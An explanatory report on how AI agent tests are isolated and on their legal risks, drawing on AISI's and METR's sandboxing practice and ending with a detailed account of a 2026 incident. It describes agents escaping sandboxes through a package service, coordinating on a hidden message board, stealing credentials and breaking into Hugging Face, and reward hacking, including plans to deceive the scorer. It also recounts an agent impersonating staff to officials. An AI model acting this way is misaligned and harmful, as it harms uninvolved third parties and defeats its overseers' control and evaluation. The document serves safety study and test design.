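# Testing AI agents safely: containing the damage and limiting the legal risk

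## Why testing an agent can itself cause harm

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, that takes many steps towards a goal on its own. Organisations test agents to learn what they can do, how they go wrong and whether to release them. The tester may work for the provider (the organisation that develops the model or offers the agent), for a contractor or a public institute, or independently. During a test, an agent may send emails, place orders, delete files or try to log in to accounts, whereas a chatbot only produces text that the tester can discard. Some of the agent's actions can affect third parties, meaning people and organisations that took no part in the test. In 2026, tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reached real organisations or people.

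Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of the problem in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*. They wanted to run agents on the open internet every day without causing irreversible harm, so they had a second language model check each web or file action before it ran and halt the test if the action looked unsafe. The check caught 98.3% of the unsafe or off-task outputs in their test data. This result is now only of historical interest, because they had written those outputs by hand and the agents of 2023 were far weaker than today's.

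### How an agent turns text into action

Suppose a company wants an agent to buy its office supplies. The agent has a browser, a company card and an email account. An employee asks it to order forty desk lamps for less than £1,200, for delivery by Friday.

The model in this agent only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions, such as making a purchase. The harness sends the model the task, a list of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request to do something like open a page or click a button. The harness carries out that request in the environment (the websites, accounts and machines that the tools reach) and adds the result, such as a screenshot or an error message, to the record. The model then receives the longer record and produces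 its next request. This loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. One attempt from start to finish is called a run.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, describe an agent's interaction with its environment as a loop. At step *t* the environment is in state *s*ₜ, the agent picks an action *a*ₜ, and the environment moves to state *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *T* is the rule by which the environment responds. The danger of a test depends on *T*. If the model only answers questions, there is no *T*, and nothing changes. In a simulated shop, the tester supplies *T* and can reset the state after every run. On the live internet, *T* includes the shop's payment system and the warehouse worker who packs the order, so the tester can't reset the state after a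 run.

An agent's text is also a poor guide to its actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and tried to talk them into forbidden tool calls. They counted the cases in which a model attempted the forbidden call but refused the request in its final message. Even when the models were told to check that every call was authorised, 219 such cases remained, across all six models. A tester who read only the final messages would have marked all 219 as safe. The models date from around the end of 2025 and the study is a self-funded preprint, so the count may not hold for current agents, but the point about method does.

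### What makes the actions hard to contain

Some actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for truly undoing an action: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever acted can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Adding a lamp to a shopping cart comes close to meeting all three. Paying for the order does not, because only the shop can return the money, and it may already have packed the lamp. An email to a supplier can never be undone, because deleting the stored copy does not make the supplier forget it. Restoring even a perfect backup can do damage. In their file experiments, it erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

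Their draft catalogue of 536 agent tools puts 115 in the most severe of five classes, which includes deliberately sending any content to outsiders. These ratings are judgements about the tools rather than measured rates of harm, and they are unsettled. When one of the two reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe.

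Testing can multiply the harm an agent does because tests repeat the same actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning (in which a model tries actions and learns from a score), warns that an exploring agent with access to a real submit or delete button can take the same irreversible action ten thousand times overnight. The guide says to train and evaluate such agents on a copy of the site, on stand-in services or in a dry-run mode, and never on the live system.

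Testers also cannot list an agent's possible actions in advance. An agent with a browser and an email account can enter any address and write any message. Even with only ten sensible options at each step, a run of 64 steps could go 10⁶⁴ different ways. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Agent Safety Testing* says that nobody can test every combination of tools, parameters and prompts for an agent with many tools, and advises testers to choose scenarios by risk.

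Choosing by risk assumes that someone can predict the risks. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run real businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café. According to an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, a fairly predictable kind of mistake. It also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After staff told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Few people listing a café's risks would have included impersonating employees to a public authority. A tester therefore has to limit what the tools can reach, because a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps.

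Longer runs also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents carry out everyday tasks, such as purchases and job applications, on live websites. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful of the eight models tested, made a median of 64 tool calls in successful runs and 120 in failed ones, and its longest failed run took 354. Suppose, for illustration, that each call has an independent 1% chance of a mistake. The chance of at least one mistake in *n* calls is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 47% for 64 calls, 70% for 120 and 97% for 354.

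In practice, an agent's mistakes are not independent of each other. Sometimes the agent notices a mistake and corrects it, and sometimes it bases everything it does afterwards on that mistake. If the purchasing agent mistakes the price of a box of ten lamps for the price of one lamp, the quantity, the total, the payment and the email to the supplier will all be consistent with each other and all be wrong. Long failures on a live site can also create unwanted traffic for its owner. Zhang and colleagues found that many of these failures consisted of repeated attempts to get past the site's defences against bots.

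Testers also remove safeguards on purpose. A commercial agent usually comes with safety classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests or outputs), and often with spending limits or a human who approves each payment. If these stay on during a test of capability, a low score may only mean that the filter worked. To find out what the model could do if somebody got round the filter, a tester has to switch it off, which leaves the agent less restrained than the one customers will use. It can be hard to tell beforehand how much the filter was preventing. In one arm of their experiment, Cartagena and Teixeira had software block the forbidden calls, and the models attempted them about as often as they did without the block. The tools were mock ones, but with real tools and no block, those attempts would have succeeded.

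Testers cannot always avoid these problems by using fake tools, and *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) explains why in general terms. A sandbox is ordinarily a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The paper arranges tests in stages, each of which removes an artificial assumption and adds a danger. A simulation lets the system act and see results, but the simulated world may be wrong. Connecting the software that will be deployed exposes integration faults but may open leaks into the network. A supervised field trial shows real operating conditions but can harm people directly. The paper adds that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. For example, a tester who replaces the card payment with a fake one learns nothing about how the real payment step behaves.

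Tests become realistic by connecting the agent to real systems, and most such connections carry the agent's actions out as well as information in. Clever design can improve this trade-off between realism and safety. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of risky add-ons for agents, replaces every outside service with a local stand-in that returns a set answer and records what the agent tried to do. The agent still faces the unsafe choice, but choosing badly does no harm. The test can't capture anything that depends on how the outside world would have answered.

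### The purchasing agent, tested three ways

The easiest test is to ask the model, in text, what should happen next if the cart contains a warranty that nobody asked for. This puts no third party at risk, and a sensible answer shows that the model knows the rule. It doesn't show whether the agent would apply the rule when using a checkout page.

Tests in a simulated shop can answer much of that. Shi and colleagues added seven kinds of deceptive design to an existing imitation of an online shop, then ran five agents through 45 shopping tasks with each design. Two of the designs are directly relevant to the purchasing agent. One added an unrequested item to the cart, and the other raised the total at checkout to 120% of the correct price. When given only a brief warning that websites may not be trustworthy, all five agents continued to checkout in every run that reached the manipulation. Explicit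 rules to check the cart and the total reduced the failure rate for unrequested items to between 11% and 27%, but the rate for the inflated price stayed between 75% and 100%.

The same experiment shows how easily a test can measure the wrong thing. With the brief warning, GPT-5.1 completed 59% of the inflated-price tasks, the best result of the five, and every one of those "successes" was an overpayment. A tester who scored only completed orders would have ranked it first. (These are models of 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may check totals more carefully.)

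No money moved in any of these runs. The benchmark in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) likewise combines a working checkout with invented accounts, addresses and payment details, so the tester can judge the agent by the order it actually placed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends keeping two sandboxes, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions unprompted and another to test whether someone can get it to bypass its controls. The remaining risk is that the agent finds a way out of the sandbox, where the invented payment details would not protect anyone.

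On a live website, the purchasing agent meets log-in checks, bot defences, odd forms and stock that runs out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of tasks in the live tests of Zhang and colleagues, far below its scores on sandboxed benchmarks. The websites account for some of that gap. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on a live shop reflect both what the agent could not do and what the site did not allow, so a live test gives a more accurate picture of the whole transaction but makes the agent's own ability harder to judge.

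Zhang and colleagues needed to keep 153 tasks on 144 real platforms from producing real orders, so they had a person complete each task first and note the one network request that would make it final. During the agent's run, software in the browser blocked that request and let everything else through. In all the human trial runs, it blocked the final request and did not block ordinary navigation by mistake. They say this protects only the task being tested and is not a general guarantee, and they left out tasks with several irreversible steps or with no single request to block. The trial runs also followed a person's route through the site, and an agent may take a different one. The purchasing agent would probably not qualify for such a test while its email account was live, because it could commit the company to an order by emailing the supplier, and a block in the browser would not stop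 the email.

Some testers go further and let the transaction happen. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent lost money running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, where staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The goods and the agent's web search were real, but The Decoder reported that its email tool was simulated. A later version in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on an order, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*; within days reporters had persuaded it to cut all prices to zero and to approve buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

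Limits of that kind work well against financial losses but do nothing about harms such as a letter to a licensing office. The trials are also growing. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their expansion from one office machine to stores and cafés in about a year. In one store, an agent called Luna interviewed applicants and hired two full-time employees, whose livelihoods then depended partly on an experiment.

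### Who is harmed, and who may bring a claim

Harm done during a test needs to be considered separately from harm done by an agent in use. The overpayments in the simulated shop harmed no one, though they are evidence that an agent in use might overpay. A false order that reaches a real supplier during a test harms that supplier, even if the provider never releases the agent or releases it with filters that would have prevented the order. Testers pick difficult tasks, repeat them many times and may remove the safeguards, so the share of test runs that end badly is not an estimate of how often customers will have the same problems. Mona's café is hard to classify because it was an experiment, but the licensing officials who received its emails were third parties to whom it looked like an ordinary business.

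Legal risk is a separate issue, and it depends on whose permission the tester lacks. Suppose a software firm sells the purchasing agent, and an unaffiliated researcher tries to trick it into buying the wrong goods. The researcher's main legal exposure is to the firm. It depends on whether the firm authorised the probing, whether its terms of service forbid it, and whether computer-crime law might treat it as access without permission. The firm can remove much of this risk by offering a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against testers who keep to stated conditions. HackerOne's safe harbor for outside testers is an example.

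Suppose a firm tests its own agent, and the agent gets into a lamp shop's customer records. The firm doesn't need a safe harbor, because it needs nobody's permission to probe its own product. But the shop agreed to nothing, and no promise between the firm and its testers can waive the shop's claims. People confuse permission to test the agent with permission to access the shop's systems because both involve "AI testing" and "authorisation", but each has to come from a different owner. A single project can need both, since an outside researcher may have the provider's written consent to attack the agent and still have to answer to the shop when one of the agent's orders goes through.

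## The UK AI Security Institute's method for isolating a test

The surest way to avoid a claim from the lamp shop is to make sure a test cannot reach it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published the software it uses to isolate its own tests. The software is built on Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI released in May 2024. Testers use Inspect to define a task, run an agent on it many times and score the results. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI published in August 2025, adds several sandboxes and a protocol for choosing between them. AISI says it has helped three other organisations adopt the sandboxes: METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

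### Where the model runs and where its actions run

Inspect divides a test between a main process and a sandbox. The main process runs the harness (the software around the model) and keeps the log. The agent's commands run in the sandbox. If the provider hosts the model, the model runs outside both, and the main process contacts it over the internet.

For example, when an agent requests a list of the files in its working folder, the main process sends the command into the sandbox and returns the output to the model, so the sandbox never needs a connection to the model.

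AISI's first reason for this arrangement is security, since all activity in the sandbox starts with a command from Inspect. The arrangement also protects credentials. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that, on a testing platform built on Inspect, the sandbox contains no key to the model, so an agent that searches every file there will not find one. Because the sandbox is a separate part, a tester can also replace a weak one with a stronger one without rewriting the task.

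This separation is only partial. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, a tool's code still runs in the main process, and only the work that the tool passes on enters the sandbox. A custom tool that fetches a web page may therefore use the main process's connection, regardless of the sandbox's network rules. The same is true of Inspect's own web search tool. AISI also expects that agents may one day attack the main process from inside the sandbox, and says it is considering how to prevent this.

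The protocol classifies isolation along three axes: the tools the agent has, the host machine its sandbox runs on, and the network.

### Tools

At the tightest setting, a model has no tools and can only produce text. A looser setting gives it a few narrow tools, such as a search of a fixed set of documents, and the loosest lets it run any code it writes. Restricting tools protects against any damage the agent could have done with the missing ones. It barely affects the speed or cost of a test but makes it much less realistic, because an agent that can only read files cannot show whether it would have deleted them. Testers find it hard to predict which tools a long task will need. AISI built its own toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some could run Python code securely but cut the agent off from the internet or the file system.

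Some providers run tools such as web search on their own servers, where the tester's sandbox has no effect. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises testers to treat these tools as network access and to leave them off in high-risk tests unless the test is about them. METR's platform can reject requests for them. The error message does not name the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under test may read the message.

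### Containers and virtual machines

The host axis concerns what happens if the agent breaks out of its sandbox. Most sandboxes are containers. A container is a group of programs with its own files and view of the machine, but it shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else running there. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel.

If an agent in a container exploits a fault in the shared kernel, it can take control of the physical machine and every other test on it. In a virtual machine, the same kind of attack gives the agent control of only the simulated machine, and it would still have to break through the software running that machine to reach the physical one. Docker, which makes the best-known container software, puts coding agents in small virtual machines for this reason, according to its *Isolation layers*. A middle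 option is gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel and handles the agent's requests in place of the real one.

AISI's toolkit covers this range with three plug-ins. Docker Compose runs a handful of containers and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plug-in simulates more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plug-in provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. Containers need careful configuration. AISI found that advanced models told to escape could often get out of containers that had common configuration mistakes.

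Stronger isolation usually takes longer to start and uses more of each machine. The developers of Ray, a system for spreading computation over many machines, say that a gVisor sandbox starts in tens of milliseconds and that hundreds can run alongside other work, while a virtual machine has to start a whole operating system. A virtual machine may also reserve a fixed share of memory and processors for the whole run, so fewer runs fit on each machine and the test costs more.

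METR's most closely monitored virtual machines record every program before it starts. On half a processor, a loop that started one program after another reached about 35 a second, compared with about 410 when it didn't have to wait for the recording. The difference disappeared when 64 such loops ran at once. The delay comes from the recording, not the virtual machine itself, and mainly affects work done one step at a time, such as building a large program. Under a fixed time limit, it could make an agent look less able than it is.

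Stronger sandboxes also make tests less realistic. None of METR's stronger sandboxes gives the agent a graphics processor, so a task that involves training a model has to run in an ordinary container. An agent can also fail a task because the sandbox cannot run the software the task needs. Old 32-bit programs fail in most of METR's virtual machines, and in one type the Chromium browser will not start unless the tester turns off Chromium's built-in sandbox.

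### The network

The network axis matters most for third parties. An agent that damages the host mainly harms the tester, but one with outbound access (any path to other networks, including indirect paths through supporting software) can harm people uninvolved in the test. The settings range from no network, to a private network connecting only the test machines, to an approved list of outside addresses, to the open internet. The network setting also depends on how well the host is isolated, because an agent that escapes to the host gains the host's network access.

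Inspect's automatically generated Docker configuration has no network access. But a custom configuration completely replaces the generated one, including the line that turns the network off, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. A tester who only wants to raise the memory limit can therefore connect the agent to the internet by accident. AISI warns of this in its documentation and tells testers to include the line in their own file.

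METR's platform blocks internet access by default, whichever configuration the tester supplies. At its "standard" level, whoever wrote the task can then allow access, but at its "strict" level only the person who sets up the whole group of tests can. If that person has allowed no internet access, a task configured to use it will not start. If that person has approved certain addresses, their list replaces the task's own.

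### Choosing a configuration and signing for it

The choice depends on what the tester expects the agent to do. When AISI published its toolkit, its main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. For a test of spreadsheet skills, for example, an ordinary container with no network is reasonable protection against that. AISI also runs tests that deliberately ask an agent to break out of a sandbox. A virtual machine with no network makes more sense for those, because a container shares the host's kernel and is a poor barrier. AISI is still researching defences against a model that attacks its sandbox without being asked.

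METR's simpler rule is to use the strict level for every test that can run under it and the standard level for the rest. The strict level combines reduced privileges, a gVisor or virtual-machine sandbox, and a network that only the organiser can open. If one of these controls is unavailable, the platform stops the run at the start instead of using a weaker sandbox. An organiser can make an exception for a task that needs a graphics processor. METR then advises compensating for the weaker barrier by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval of actions or using separate hardware.

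At AISI, a technical lead and a senior responsible owner, the British civil service's term for the person who answers for a project's outcome, decide case by case. The pairing makes sense because the technical lead knows what a setting blocks, while the owner can accept the remaining risk or cancel the test. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly wants named people or groups to be responsible for what any agent does in higher-risk uses, and an isolated, disconnected environment for particularly high-risk activities. Sign-off settles who is responsible inside the organisation, but it does not give the agent permission to enter anyone else's systems.

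### An example: an agent that needs to install packages

Suppose a tester wants to know how well an agent fixes bugs in Python programs. Most Python programs use packages, which are code that other people have published, usually on a public index called PyPI. The tester has to decide how the agent will get these packages.

| Network setting | What the test can measure | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
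| No network, packages installed beforehand | How well the agent repairs code with the packages it has | Escape to the host; tools that run outside the sandbox |
| Approved list with PyPI's addresses | Also whether it chooses suitable packages and gets them to work together | Data sent to an approved address; faults in the package service |
| Open internet | Also how it finds documentation and uses code from elsewhere | Contact with any public system; answers copied from the web |

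When the sandbox has no network, the tester builds the packages into its disk image. Inspect's option for offline machines checks that every image is present before the first run. The tester still has to guess which packages the agent will need. If a sensible repair depends on a missing package, the agent fails and the score understates its ability. Putting a copy of part of the package index on a private network inside the test can reduce this problem. The copy has to be complete beforehand, because one that fetches missing packages on request has its own connection to the internet.

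An approved list avoids the guessing. METR's example names two addresses, one for the index and one for the files. On most of METR's strict configurations, traffic to approved addresses passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that accepts requests to read and blocks ordinary uploads. An agent can copy a code repository from GitHub but cannot send changes back. METR cautions that this restricts only the type of request. A request to read can still carry data out, and the tester does not control what the other site does when it receives one. The package service also has faults of its own, and it failed as a barrier in OpenAI's test that reached Hugging Face. Because the list identifies the outside owners, the tester can check their terms before the run.

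Open internet access is necessary for testing how an agent behaves among ordinary websites, but it makes the repair task's score harder to interpret. If the faults come from public projects, the repairs are probably online too, and an agent can get a high score by copying one. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent scores well in a way the task's designers did not intend. Open access can also weaken oversight. In several of METR's configurations, opening the whole internet removes the proxy that logs requests and blocks uploads, which leaves the tester with less evidence if a third party asks what the agent did. AISI's own incident happened in a test with open internet access.

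For this task, the sensible choice is no network access or a complete local copy of the packages. The approved list is worth the risk if choosing packages is part of the skill being tested. Open access is justified only if the tester wants to study how the agent does its research.

### Precautions that isolation does not supply

Isolation limits which systems an agent can reach, but it does not control what the agent does in them. For example, a purchasing agent with access to only one approved shop can still buy the wrong lamps from it.

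Credentials inside the sandbox should therefore be useless outside the test. In one setup for evaluations that need outside services, AISI let its agent see only dummy keys. If a service requires a real credential, the tester can create one for that run, with the fewest possible permissions, and delete it afterwards.

A test needs separate spending caps for calls to the model and for purchases the agent makes. Each call costs money, and an agent stuck in a loop can make thousands of them. The Engineering Playbook, a wider guide to AISI's testing infrastructure, includes a layer between researchers and model providers that AISI says lets an organisation control costs and audit calls. The bank or card issuer should enforce the cap on purchases, because an agent can ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions.

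*Sandboxing Agent Code* (2026), a practical guide, likewise recommends enforcing time limits from outside the process, since code can ignore its own timer or start other programs that keep running after it stops. The guide also sets limits on memory, disk space and the number of processes, and treats every file leaving the sandbox as untrusted until someone has scanned it.

Someone also has to be able to stop the test. METR's platform has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that deletes it at once. A person can also review tool calls live and end a run that goes beyond its scope. The commands are useful only if someone with the authority to use them is watching throughout the run, including overnight. Stopping a run can't recall an email the agent has already sent, so the procedure should assign someone to contact the third party.

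The tester should check that every task can be solved under the test's settings, most simply by running a known solution in the same sandbox first. METR notes that if the tester has left a necessary address off the approved list, the platform reports no error and the agent's connections simply fail. The tester may then mistake a configuration fault for a lack of ability or, worse, the agent may have no permitted way to finish and spend the run looking for one that is not permitted. A trial run also lets the tester check which addresses the sandbox can reach, including any that it should not.

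### Published guidance

AISI released the Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026, according to Verik Editorial's *The Substrate That Was Open-Sourced*. One of the playbook's five layers, "Isolate", covers matching containment to the risk of the work. AISI describes the release as a snapshot that it will keep updating.

The United States is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, CAISI asked for comments by 9 March on the security of AI agents and said the answers might inform technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). As of early October, CAISI does not appear to have published guidelines on secure environments for testing agents.

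Other bodies have published work on related subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, issued early best practices for safety evaluations in July 2024 and a brief on incident reporting and response in May 2026. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, examined how outside evaluators can get secure access to closed models, but it did not focus on how they run their tests.

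Testers have to rely mostly on the documentation of Inspect and of platforms such as METR's for exact settings. That documentation changes along with the software, so a team that approves a configuration should record which version it used and repeat its checks after each update.

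## OpenAI's test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test. It noticed the intrusion, shut the agents out and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

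Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### The test and its sandbox

ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI was running, contains 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a flag, a hidden piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions limited the agents to that vulnerability and stated that getting the flag any other way would count as failure.

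OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safety classifiers and left out its products' usual instructions and harness. In its later experiments, those instructions and that harness made attacks on out-of-scope systems far rarer. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

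The sandboxes had no direct internet access, so OpenAI let agents install packages through Artifactory, a shared JFrog service that OpenAI ran inside its own research network. Artifactory fetched packages on request, so it had the outbound access that the sandboxes lacked. Agents in many different sandboxes could reach it, and they could see traces of each other's activity there because JFrog had not designed it to keep users apart. It therefore gave agents a way around the isolation OpenAI had intended, both from the internet and from each other.

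### Warnings from May to July

The incident began during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent could not open the files without internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On 12 May, another agent could not get a protein database it needed and left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

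By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had. Also on 26 May, agents in a separate project found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They used these to create a repository and set up a web traffic relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, but its agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

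On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

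This was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. The alert had worked, and staff had understood much of what was happening. Prevention required only a rule that an agent caught attacking the systems around its test must stop, not new security technology. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Late on 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to the package service that it stopped working. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they had found and removed the shared login from new projects. OpenAI also reported a vulnerability to JFrog. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The repairs addressed specific flaws, but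 the service was still connected to the internet, and the same research model was about to use it again.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At six minutes past midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website.

### The break-in

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and some of them ran for days. One agent concluded that its task was impossible because the target program discarded the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit. Late on 8 July, that agent started what became the main message board with a message asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to METR, by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

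On 9 July, an agent broke out of its container and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead. The same day, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and began using it as a relay.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The agents combined these with weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. Early on 11 July they obtained confidential information from one of its servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

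METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them soon joined it.

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July.

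OpenAI still had not connected any of this to its test. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own systems led to the answer. Agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents had left on the package service and used it to regain administrator access. From there, agents got into OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

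On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. The company had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. That match and other traces in Hugging Face's records connected the two investigations. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

### The harm to third parties

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They took credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. They also copied users' private data, including a 731 MB file from one account, and put some of the data they took in public repositories. One agent edited a private code repository and proposed a change to Hugging Face's software, but the change never went into use.

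Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew who the attacker was. The disclosure reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company also checked the software it distributes and found it clean. It still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. It reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

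In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach points out that a finding of "no evidence" depends on what the logs recorded. He notes that a more detailed account from Hugging Face on 27 July added findings about customers' content.

OpenAI had switched its safety filters off for the test, but the filters on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's investigation. When Hugging Face tried to use these models to analyse the attacker's commands, the filters blocked its requests because they looked like hacking. It had to run an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

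The agents also ran code in a Modal customer's application, although Modal says they did not compromise its own platform. They used a customer's account at another online service, which OpenAI does not name, to store stolen credentials and attack files. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that service beyond the use of the account. OpenAI also says the incident did not affect its own products or its customers' data.

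JFrog had to repair its software. Its release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The repairs benefit other companies that use the software, but they do not undo the harm to Hugging Face.

None of these parties had agreed to the test, which matters for both criminal and civil liability. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for other kinds of redress, at least in public. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he wanted OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

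### Why the agents left their task

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. For example, a vulnerability may crash a program without giving an attacker any way to retrieve the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22% of the 898, that no model had ever solved. But these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

To compare the two groups fairly, suppose the agents discussed *N* tasks. Then 0.93*N* of these came from the 198 unsolved tasks, and 0.07*N* came from the other 700. The ratio between the two rates is:

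(0.93*N* / 198) ÷ (0.07*N* / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as another task. Because 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved. Agents may have solved some of the impossible ones by getting the flag another way, since OpenAI's scorer did not check which vulnerability they had used.

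The comparison also cannot show whether the agents behaved this way because the tasks were impossible. Agents work longer on tasks they cannot solve, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. A very hard task might therefore have a similar effect to an impossible one. Either way, testers could remove tasks that nobody has solved, or let an agent report that a task cannot be done without counting that report as a failure.

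Difficulty only partly explains why the agents attacked other systems instead of giving up. OpenAI says reward hacking during training also contributed. In one task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The training system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely.

Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of the machine, changed the time there, and also received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of probing had become more common as training went on.

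The research model's persistence made matters worse. OpenAI values persistence because useful tasks can take a long time, but an agent that rarely gives up will eventually try methods outside the rules. OpenAI had also rewarded its models for cooperating through an official messaging tool. It believes this taught them to cooperate in other ways, even when the tool was turned off.

OpenAI's own timeline shows that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in had appeared several times before. In May, agents misused the package service to get round missing files on a spreadsheet task and a protein task. In July, agents running on a different model attacked OpenAI's own systems. The break-in may have been unusual in scale, but these earlier cases make it hard to accept entirely OpenAI's description of it as the result of a rare combination of events.

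### What the agents were looking for

Early reports, such as Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, said the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. OpenAI still gives much the same explanation in its technical report, which says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

METR reached a different conclusion. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they obtained the flags. So instead of simply submitting them, the agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked.

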